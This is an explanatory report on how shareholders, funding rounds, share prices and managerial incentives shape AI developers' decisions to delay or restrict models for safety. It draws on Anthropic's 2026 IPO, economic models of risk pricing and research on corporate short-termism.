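# Investor and market reactions as a constraint on AI developers' safety decisions

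## AI developers, their investors and the decisions at issue

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence sometimes hold back a product, or stop work on it, because they think it could do serious harm. This restraint mostly benefits the public, but most of its cost falls on the company and those with a financial stake in it: shareholders, lenders, employees who own shares, suppliers of computing power, and large customers. Who can penalize a developer for slowing down for safety, and how? Does the prospect of a penalty change what developers decide?

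The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. For years, the publicly traded ones were firms such as Google and Meta, which earned their money from other businesses. In June 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, calls Anthropic the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public. If Anthropic makes an AI decision its shareholders dislike, they have no other business to fall back on, whereas shareholders in Google's parent company still own part of a search business.

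### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is an action that a developer takes mainly to reduce harm from AI, even though it lowers revenue or sales or slows the developer down. This excludes a filter that customers want anyway, because the developer gives up nothing by adding it and investors have no reason to resist it.

The most common of these decisions is probably a delay, in which a company holds back a finished model, for example for three months, while testers find out whether it would help someone make a weapon. A pause stops work already under way, as when a developer halts a training run because the model has reached computers it was not supposed to access. In a restricted release, the company releases only part of the model or limits who can use it. In 2019, OpenAI initially published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. A developer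 can also refuse a contract or the terms a customer wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models is an example. A company can also move staff to safety work, for example by reassigning fifty engineers from a paid coding product to build monitoring tools. Outsiders may never learn of the reassignment, though it will make the product later or worse.

The word "mainly" makes the definition hard to apply, because outsiders see only the act and the stated reason, which may not be the real one. OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing are a mild example. In a June 2026 statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, the company said a listing might be some way off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. By September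 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a more specific reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him ruling out 2026 and citing the work that safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) would require. Perhaps safety was the reason all along, or perhaps it was one of several. Putting off a listing holds back no model, so it falls outside the definition, but the same doubt applies to delays that fall inside it, since a company whose new model has disappointed its own engineers has a strong incentive to describe the late launch as caution.

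### Shares, valuations and who gets the money

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to a portion of whatever the company pays its owners and, usually, to a vote on matters such as who sits on the board of directors. A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it listed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports from the company's final prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to buyers, that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the total. The total must then have been about 13.3 billion shares, worth about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's valuation at listing is usually given as $1.5 trillion because that figure is "fully diluted", as Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at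 about $1.5tn*. It includes shares that the company may have to create later, for instance when employees use their options to buy stock or when lenders swap their loans for shares.

Buyers paid for only a small part of the company, and the valuations of $1.5 trillion and $1.1 trillion apply their price per share to the rest.

Unlisted companies sell new shares in funding rounds, in which a handful of investors agree on a price with the company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion this way at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the round's investors together got a little under 7% of the company. Everyone who already held shares then owned a smaller fraction of the company, which investors call dilution. Shareholders accept dilution when they expect the new money to make the whole company worth more.

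In a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company's shares are sold to the public, and holders can trade them on an exchange from then on. The company receives money only for new shares, and Anthropic's IPO included both new and existing ones. Anthropic (2026) reported at the close of the offering that buyers had taken 1,127,000,000 shares for about $93.5 billion. First-day reports gave a total of $81.3 billion because the banks running the sale had not yet used their right to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic created and sold 1,103,351,354 of the shares and received about $91.6 billion, before fees. The other 23,648,646 already existed and, according to Dina, belonged to the seven co-founders. The sellers received about $2 billion for them.

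That second kind of transaction is a secondary sale, in which one holder sells existing shares to another and the company gets no money. Every ordinary trade on a stock exchange is a secondary sale. Private companies have them too, often as a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares from employees at a set price. Ben's Bites' *Sources*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's employees sold shares in a tender offer at a $350 billion valuation before the listing, but sold fewer than investors wanted to buy.

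Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of new shares at the same $83 price to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. This brought its total proceeds to nearly $118 billion. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $86.2 billion including the extra shares its banks sold.

Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed at just over $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, puts at 17% above the offer price. On 13.3 billion shares, the day's gain comes to more than $180 billion. Anthropic received none of that money, and it would have lost none if the shares had fallen by the same amount. Likewise, when journalists write that a safety decision "cost" a company billions of dollars,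 the shareholders bear that loss. It affects the company only through what shareholders, including managers and employees who own shares, do next.

### Who owns the frontier developers

Six American companies make up most of the field, and by December 2026 OpenAI was the only one of them still in private hands.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | How its shares get a price | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
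| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Daily trading | Public shareholders; the founders hold shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Listed | Daily trading | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft | Listed | Daily trading | Public shareholders, none with control |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed June 2026 at $1.77 trillion | Daily trading | Elon Musk, other early holders, public shareholders |
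| Anthropic | Listed 19 November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion | Daily trading | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders 12.6%; employees, earlier investors and the public hold the rest |
| OpenAI | Private; has filed confidentially, plans to list in 2027 | Funding rounds; $852 billion in March 2026 | Microsoft 27% and the OpenAI Foundation 26% in October 2025; employees and other investors hold the rest |

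The OpenAI percentages date from just after 28 October 2025, when the company finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Statesman's *Explained* values Microsoft's stake at that point at $135 billion and the stake of the Foundation, the nonprofit from which OpenAI grew, at $130 billion. In February 2026, according to Verdict, OpenAI was raising another $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion, with SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia among the backers. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors in that round would get about 13% of the company, and a holder with 27% who bought nothing would fall to between 23% and 24%. OpenAI has also sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its registration papers for a listing, which starts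 the regulator's review without making the company's accounts public.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders have invested in more than one way. Besides its shares, Amazon holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Lichtenberg reports that converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, although their terms allow conversion only while Amazon owns 12% or less. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares. Anthropic's founders and a trust hold most of the power to choose its directors, under an arrangement that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as "novel".

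The same companies appear repeatedly in the table. Google develops frontier models and owns more than an eighth of a rival. Microsoft trains its own models, has a large stake in OpenAI and bought into Anthropic in November. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and concedes that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or contain. When Anthropic delays a model, such an owner loses as a shareholder but may gain as the seller of a competing model, so it is not obvious whether it would favor the delay.

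### The channels of pressure

Unhappy investors can put pressure on a developer in several ways. The most visible is through the share price. Holders who dislike a decision sell, and the lower price makes everyone who keeps shares poorer, including managers. A developer that has promised to spend far more than it earns must also keep persuading others to fund the difference. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, compared with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Partners and large customers can take their business elsewhere or press for different terms, and sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year. Employees who hold shares have savings at stake, and a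 developer can hardly work without them. Shareholders can also vote or sue where the law and the company's rules allow it.

These channels differ in speed and in who controls them. A share price can drop within minutes of an announcement as thousands of people who never speak to the company trade its shares. A cloud partner may take months to act, but it is a single firm that can tell the company exactly what it wants. The mix of owners also matters. Retail investors, members of the public who buy on their own account, can sell their shares but are in no position to negotiate with the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offered shares for retail investors.

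### Pressure without a daily price

A private company may still face pressure from investors, but it has no publicly traded share price to fall on the day it announces a delay. OpenAI's remark about things being easier in private suggests that its managers see some advantage in this.

But only one of the channels needs a stock exchange. A private developer that expects to raise money next spring already has reason to care about the price investors will offer then. If a long safety pause had halved the valuation in Anthropic's May 2026 round, existing owners would have given up about 13.5% of the company to raise the same $65 billion, instead of less than 7%. Managers can calculate this dilution in advance and may worry about it for months before anyone offers a price. A private company with plenty of cash and no round planned has less reason to worry. Unlike a company whose shares trade daily,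 it can wait out a bad month, and the delayed model may be on sale and earning revenue by the time it next has to sell shares.

A private company's valuation can also affect its shareholders' accounts. When Anthropic completed a funding round in early 2026, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stake in its accounts. It told Fortune (2026) that the increase came from the round and the conversion of some of its notes into shares. Lichtenberg reports that from January to September, while Anthropic was still unlisted, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, mostly Anthropic. A listed shareholder can thus expose a private firm to the stock market's attention. If a safety decision lowers the price of Anthropic's next round, Amazon's investors will see the effect in Amazon's results.

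Employees can also put pressure on a developer whose shares aren't listed. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, that more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and that he returned within five days. OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, but it had employees who owned part of it and a large investor, Microsoft, that was ready to hire Altman. Backers can also sue an unlisted company. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit origins. OpenAI won in May 2026, but Musk said he would appeal.

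A planned listing adds further pressure, because once a company tells its employees and backers that it means to go public, they begin to judge its decisions by their effect on the offer price. According to the Financial Times account that Dina cites, investors talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion over the summer of 2026 but settled for about $1.5 trillion in November, amid a slide in AI stocks that had little to do with Anthropic's own actions. A company in that position has reason to avoid adding bad news of its own. OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027, is entering the same period.

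## How a safety decision changes what a company is worth

Investors value a share by the payments they expect from it, counting later payments for less than earlier ones. Delaying a new model for safety reasons lowers that value because the company sells the model later and may lose some customers for good. The delay also raises the value by making the company less likely to cause an accident that would badly damage it. Whether the share price should rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

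### Costs and benefits of a delay

Let C be the cost of the delay to the company: the profit it postpones, plus the profit from customers who go to a rival and stay there. Suppose the extra time lets engineers fix something, and that this lowers the probability of a damaging event by d. The event might be the theft of the model, or an attack on a hospital network by the model itself. L_firm is what shareholders would lose if the event happened. L_total is what everyone would lose, shareholders included. Shareholders gain from the delay if

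d × L_firm > C

and society gains if

d × L_total > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs a company's shareholders $15 billion but makes a harmful event less likely. The event would cost shareholders $500 billion and society as a whole $5 trillion. Shareholders break even if the delay cuts the chance of the event by 3 percentage points, such as from 5% to 2%, while society breaks even at 0.3 points. If the delay cuts the chance by one point, it saves shareholders an expected $5 billion, so the company should lose $10 billion of its value, even though the delay prevents $50 billion of expected harm overall.

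The shareholders in this example are patient, and they agree with everyone else about the size of the risk. They oppose the delay because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Real investors have some idea of what belongs in L_firm. In Lauricella's interview for *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes expected failures by AI agents to hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among corporate customers. He also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases, which is a concern about C.

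Anthropic's prospectus covers the same subject at much greater length. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the risk section takes up about 30% of the filing and treats catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business school dean, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that looks at who bore the harm. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on software. Such harms count toward L_total, but they enter L_firm only if a court, a regulator or an angry customer makes the developer pay. Chakravorti thinks shareholders may eventually bear some of the cost. Stricter liability would therefore bring the two break-even points closer together.

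The least reliable number is d. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh argued in a May 2026 speech that economists' standard tools suit risks that someone can price but work poorly for enormous events whose probabilities are uncertain (Australian Treasury, 2026). An analyst can make a fair guess at the sales a developer loses in six weeks, but has almost no way to check a claim that six weeks of security work removes two points of risk. This probably leads investors to give C more weight than the formula would.

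### When rivals delay too

The invented $15 billion loss could consist of $5 billion in postponed profit and $10 billion from customers lost to rivals. If every serious rival delays for the same period, those customers have nowhere better to go, so C falls to $5 billion and the shareholders' break-even point falls from 3 percentage points to 1.

Rivals would have earned the $10 billion, so society would not have lost it. Society's true break-even point is therefore nearer 0.1 than 0.3, although C leaves out what people lose by waiting for a useful model.

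Competitors also affect d. If thieves might steal a company's model, better security at that company helps regardless of what its competitors do. But if the danger is that any model of a certain strength could help someone build a weapon, one company's delay achieves little when a competitor releases an equally strong model a month later, and the cautious company has still lost its customers. It may also suffer from a competitor's accident if governments respond with rules for the whole industry.

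A developer that wants to slow down has a financial reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called for an industry slowdown and for a block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The shorter wait is what one would expect if waiting alone costs a company more than waiting together, though there may be practical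 reasons to start with a short trial.

### What a delay signals

So far investors have learned nothing from the announcement except that there will be a delay. In reality they know very little about unreleased models, and a delay gives them evidence. Write S for the change in the company's value that comes from what they infer. The total change is then

d × L_firm − C + S,

and S can easily be the largest term.

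Suppose investors had put the chance of the damaging event at 2%. The announcement persuades them that it was 5%, and that the delay will bring it down to 3%. The delay avoids $10 billion in expected losses but costs $15 billion, so it makes shareholders $5 billion poorer. Investors also learn that the risk was already three points higher than they had thought, which takes off another $15 billion. The company loses $20 billion in value that day, and a commentator who blamed the whole loss on the delay would overstate its net cost fourfold.

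The signal can also be favorable. When a company says its next model needs unusual safeguards, investors may conclude that the model is unusually capable. If they had already estimated the risk correctly, and they raise their estimate of future profits by $40 billion, the shares gain $35 billion even though the delay costs shareholders $5 billion.

Investors could have read Anthropic's November announcement in several of these ways. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. If investors believed him, that ruled out the most alarming explanation. Nolan reports that rumors had spread the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. The shares opened about 7% higher. Investors may have inferred that Anthropic had a stronger model, or they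 may have liked its caution, but we can't tell which from the opening price.

They had to guess at C too, since Anthropic said it might extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Shareholders can infer from news like that how managers are likely to behave next time. If investors decide that a company willing to give up six weeks now will later give up six months, the share price will reflect the later delay too.

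Managers who expect investors to interpret a safety delay unfavorably have an incentive to avoid sending that signal, either by releasing on schedule or by giving a more routine reason for the delay.

### Why shareholders' losses have a ceiling

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company cannot pay what it owes its creditors and victims, the most its shareholders can lose is the value of their shares. Without this rule, few people would invest in companies they cannot supervise, but it also caps L_firm. For Anthropic at its offer price, the cap is about $1.1 trillion.

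If the accident wipes the company out, that ceiling replaces the $500 billion in the example. With C at $15 billion, shareholders then break even at about 1.4 percentage points. If the accident is ten times worse for the world, with an L_total of $50 trillion, society's break-even point falls from 0.3 points to 0.03, but the shareholders' stays at 1.4 because they had already lost everything in the smaller accident. Victims, insurers and governments absorb the rest. Shareholders and society therefore disagree most about the worst accidents, which frontier developers' safety decisions are largely meant to prevent.

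A company in financial trouble is an even harder case. If its shares are worth only $20 billion and a quick release might multiply that by five, its shareholders could gain $80 billion but lose at most $20 billion. Lenders would be more cautious because they don't share in the gains, but they too can lose only what they lent.

### Why markets barely price extinction

Some AI researchers and developers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the return on stocks and bonds alike would then be −100%. Investors can protect themselves against one developer's bankruptcy by selling its shares and buying government bonds, but no asset protects them against extinction. Fear of extinction therefore gives them no reason to value a reckless developer below a careful one.

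*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) expresses an asset's price as the expected value of M × Y. Y is what the asset pays at a future date, and M, the stochastic discount factor, is how much investors today value a dollar at that date, given the circumstances then. M is zero after extinction, so extinction scenarios add nothing to any asset's price. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date therefore depends only on the futures in which people survive.

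A delay that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points should therefore raise the price of a developer's shares, and of other long-lived assets, by about 0.1%. For Anthropic, that gain is roughly $1.1 billion, much less than the $15 billion the delay costs in the example.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a possible exception. In its model, people buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI, which makes these shares more expensive than others. A higher risk of extinction narrows this price gap because the insurance pays out in fewer possible futures. However, AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface warns that it contains errors, including some in how it treats extinction.

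If relative prices do not register the risk, the general level of interest rates might. Chow and colleagues start from a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and σ is how willing they are to shift consumption between periods. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI pushed growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save and want to borrow. Fear of extinction raises ρ. People who doubt they will live to spend their savings save less, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about one percentage point to the real rate.

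Some evidence suggests that individuals behave this way. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives and people began to save more. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The effect is harder to test in whole economies, and Chow and colleagues concede that lower saving by some individuals need not change interest rates.

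At the end of 2022 the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. In the blog post that the paper grew out of, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it. Real rates have since climbed, but two explanations for the rise don't depend on anyone fearing extinction. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavier borrowing by governments and AI firms, and notes that by August 2026 real rates in the big economies were the highest in over ten years. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November.

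Other writers doubt that interest rates could reflect this information at all. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to imagine a machine that pays $100 the day after AI either ends the world or makes everyone rich. The machine is worthless to whoever owns it on the last day, so nobody should pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. Well-informed investors therefore can't profit from betting on such an outcome. They can only spend more of their own money, and the post estimates that tens of millions of people would have to do so before interest rates moved. One commenter replied that many investors do profit from betting on AI, because they think property might still matter afterward. The post's author agreed. But this reply covers only futures in which investors survive, so it doesn't show how they could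 profit from correctly predicting extinction.

*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* raises a separate objection. Interest rates also depend on how much people value extra money, and that value could stay high despite growth, for instance because AI creates new things worth buying. Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In his model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. These objections weaken the link between rates and growth but leave the link between rates and extinction mostly intact. They also make it harder to read a given rate as evidence of either.

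Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect directly by tracking US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if investors thought that each new model brought extinction nearer. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of their model, the average fall in yields after a release corresponds to a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, or of 0.049 points in expected consumption growth.

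That first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because "extreme outcome" covers both extinction and a world of such plenty that money no longer matters. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, showed that asset prices can't be used to distinguish the two. The price of ordinary Treasury bonds also moved relative to inflation-protected ones, which a change in the probability of extreme outcomes alone would not explain. The authors list other possible explanations, such as AI gains flowing to wealthy households that save a lot. The results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show that they have priced in extinction.

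Welfare calculations that do count extinction in full give very different results from market valuations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares scenarios of faster growth and existential risk from society's point of view and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, although the results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk.

### Investors who own the whole market

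Many shareholders own shares in many companies, not just one as assumed so far. A universal owner is an investor, typically a large pension fund or index fund manager, whose holdings are spread so widely that they resemble the economy as a whole. If an AI developer's accident shuts down banks and hospitals, the universal owner loses money on its shares in the banks and hospital chains. It also owns shares in the developer's rivals, so it loses nothing when customers switch to them.

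Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and that $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in total losses would fall on listed companies. The $10 billion in lost business moves from one of the fund's holdings to another, which leaves $5 billion of real cost. The fund breaks even if the delay lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, while people who own only the developer's shares need a reduction of 3 points. The difference is even greater for extinction risk, since reducing it by 0.1 points would add about $5 billion to the value of a $5 trillion portfolio.

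Even in theory, the fund's interests still differ from society's. The other $3 trillion of losses falls on people and institutions whose troubles never affect a share price. The fund also owns chipmakers and cloud companies, which sell less when developers slow down.

The larger problem is that index fund managers have little reason to act on the argument. If our fund could secure a delay that cut the risk by one percentage point, listed companies as a group would gain $15 billion after costs, and the fund's clients would get 5% of that, or $750 million. A manager that charges a yearly fee of 0.05% of assets would earn an extra $375,000 a year. To seek the delay, it would have to hire people who understand frontier AI well enough to argue with the developer's engineers, and it could not be sure of winning.

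If an index fund spends money pressing an AI developer to slow down, competing funds that hold the same shares gain just as much without spending anything. Savers choose index funds mainly for low fees and for following the index closely, and a successful intervention raises the index along with the fund, so it doesn't improve the manager's record against competitors. A threat to sell would carry little weight, because the fund has to hold whatever is in the index. The case for pressing several developers to slow down together is stronger in theory, but asking competitors to restrict what they sell risks violating antitrust law.

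An index fund that accepted all these costs would still need some power over the developer. At Anthropic, the founders and a trust have most of the power to choose the directors the fund would be trying to persuade.

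## How share prices influence managers, and what this has done to safety in other industries

Managers have several reasons to care about a fall in the share price, even though it takes no cash from the company and even if they aren't selling shares. Economists have debated since at least the 1980s whether this concern leads to short-termism, meaning that companies give up long-run value to improve results or the share price now. Most of their evidence concerns research budgets, factories and quarterly profits, but a few studies measure safety.

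### Why managers watch the price

Listed companies pay senior managers partly in shares and options that vest, or become theirs to sell, over several years, so a chief executive with a large block vesting in March wants the share price to be high that month. A low price also makes it easier for a buyer to offer shareholders slightly more than the market price, take control and replace the managers, who may have to give up their own shares at the offer price too. If the company expects to issue new shares, managers also want a high price so that it can raise the money with fewer shares and dilute existing shareholders less.

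Managers also try to meet earnings targets to protect their reputations. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) quotes one executive on the quarterly earnings forecast: "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." More than three-quarters of the finance executives surveyed agreed that meeting such targets helps the management team's reputation, while only 40% said it helps employees earn bonuses.

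Not all of these reasons apply equally to AI developers. The way Anthropic's directors are chosen would make it hard for a hostile buyer to replace its managers, but the company's computing commitments give it a strong reason to care about the price it could get for new shares.

### Stein's model of hidden cuts

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that a manager who cares about the share price has no reason to be short-sighted, because investors can work out that a company is underinvesting in its future, and the share price will fall. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this argument fails if investors can't see everything the manager does.

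In simple form, Stein's manager maximizes

w × P + (1 − w) × V.

P is today's share price, V is the company's long-run value, and w is the weight the manager puts on today's price. Depending on the company, w might stand for the fraction of her shares she expects to sell soon, the chance of a takeover, or the need to raise money.

Investors see the company's profit but not everything behind it. The manager can raise this year's profit by skipping an investment whose cost would have disappeared into general expenses, such as extra staff to look after clients. Next year's profit then falls by more than this year's rose. Investors cannot tell whether profit went up because business improved or because the manager cut something, and on average a higher profit now does predict higher profits later. Suppose that for each extra dollar of profit this year, they raise their forecast for every future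 year by a dollars. If they require a yearly return of r, the extra dollar adds a/r to the share price. Stein's manager will then make a hidden investment only if its return is at least h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + w × a/r).

If w is zero, h equals r and the manager invests exactly as much as she should. But if r is 10%, w is only 5% and a is one half, h is about 45%, so the manager turns down a hidden investment that would return 40% in a year.

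Investors know that managers inflate profits, so they mark the reported figures down. A manager who stops inflating them gains nothing, because investors mark down her honest figures too. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. Everyone would prefer that the manager invest properly and investors believe her, but if they did believe her, she would gain by cheating.

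In the earlier example, investors knew about the developer's delay and could judge it. Much safety work is closer to Stein's hidden investment. If a developer cuts the testing of a new model from eight weeks to five, outsiders see the product arrive and earn revenue three weeks sooner, but they don't see which tests the engineers dropped. Stein expects managers to spare spending that investors can easily identify, such as a new factory. A developer under pressure might therefore keep a well-known safety team but shorten tests that outsiders don't know about.

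Publishing safety budgets would only partly help. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, extend a related model to a case in which investors can see everything a company invests but don't know how much it should invest. In the model, managers still invest too little. Investors in AI are in this position with safety work because they can hardly check what it achieves.

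Stein's model also affects how to interpret the stock market's reaction to news. Researchers in the 1980s found that share prices outside the oil industry tended to rise when companies announced more investment, and Jensen took this as evidence that managers had no reason to hold back on investment. Stein replied that if managers approve only exceptionally good projects, investors should be especially pleased to hear of one. For the same reason, an AI developer's share price may rise when it announces a safety delay, even if it delays far too rarely.

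### What executives say they would do

Graham and colleagues surveyed executives and received usable answers from 401 companies, most of them listed, a response rate of 10.4%. When asked what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss an earnings target, 80% said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said it would change accounting assumptions, which the recent Enron scandal had made riskier to do or to admit.

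The survey also described a project with a return of 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so taking it would make shareholders richer. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share.

Most of these executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish even small earnings misses severely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were a penny below forecast. Investors assume that a healthy company can always find an extra penny, so they treat a miss as a sign of hidden trouble.

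In the survey, 72% of technology companies said they would delay a project, compared with 53% of other companies. But only one in ten of those surveyed replied, and the questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not match what executives do. Executives may also have understated the problem because they didn't want to admit to destroying value.

### What companies do

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, studied whether chief executives cut investment when they have shares to sell. Executives may sell shares and cut investment because they know business is about to get worse, so the researchers measured how many shares and options were due to vest each quarter, which mostly depends on awards made years earlier. When that amount was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock in the quarter. Growth in research and capital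 spending slowed by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, or about 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies also became more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives tended to sell just after it came out.

This is good evidence that the timing of pay affects real decisions. It is less clear that the decisions were bad, because some chief executives spend too much when nobody is watching, and the cuts may have removed waste. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of greater efficiency at the same companies and found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which is some evidence against that explanation. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that the vesting study could not use later share returns to settle the question, because too many other decisions affect them.

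Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, whose owners often run the business themselves and rarely sell. Asker and colleagues used accounting data on private American companies from 2001 to 2011 and matched each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private companies increased their fixed assets by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. The private companies' investment also responded 4.4 times as strongly to new opportunities, measured by sales growth.

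To test whether private companies are simply badly run and spend too freely, Asker and colleagues compared industries in which share prices react strongly to earnings news with industries in which they hardly react. Where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally to opportunities. The gap appeared only as prices became more sensitive, and it came from changes in how listed companies responded, as a short-termism model predicts.

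The study has two limitations that matter a great deal for AI. The low responsiveness holds for the smaller nine-tenths of listed companies, but the largest tenth respond to opportunities more strongly than the private companies do. The data also did not cover research and development, on which frontier developers spend much of their money.

Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, had those figures from American corporate tax returns and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Listed companies invested about as much as similar private ones in physical capital and roughly 50% more in research relative to their assets. Pressure over earnings reduced this lead but did not eliminate it. Listing may not have caused the difference. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary of this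 work, notes that a company about to expand its research may go public to pay for it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stock markets generally deprive long-term projects of money.

Going public may affect the kind of research a company does more than the amount. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Weaker companies might withdraw more often, which would bias a simple comparison, so he used changes in the NASDAQ index while each offering was being marketed. A slump in those weeks leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. In a placebo test, NASDAQ movements outside those weeks had no effect on later innovation, which supports the method.

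Going public did not change the number of patents companies produced, but it cut the patents' novelty, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%. Andrews (2013), describing an earlier version of the study for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The newly listed companies hired new inventors and bought technology from outside. Patent quality fell more at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so was less protected against investors.

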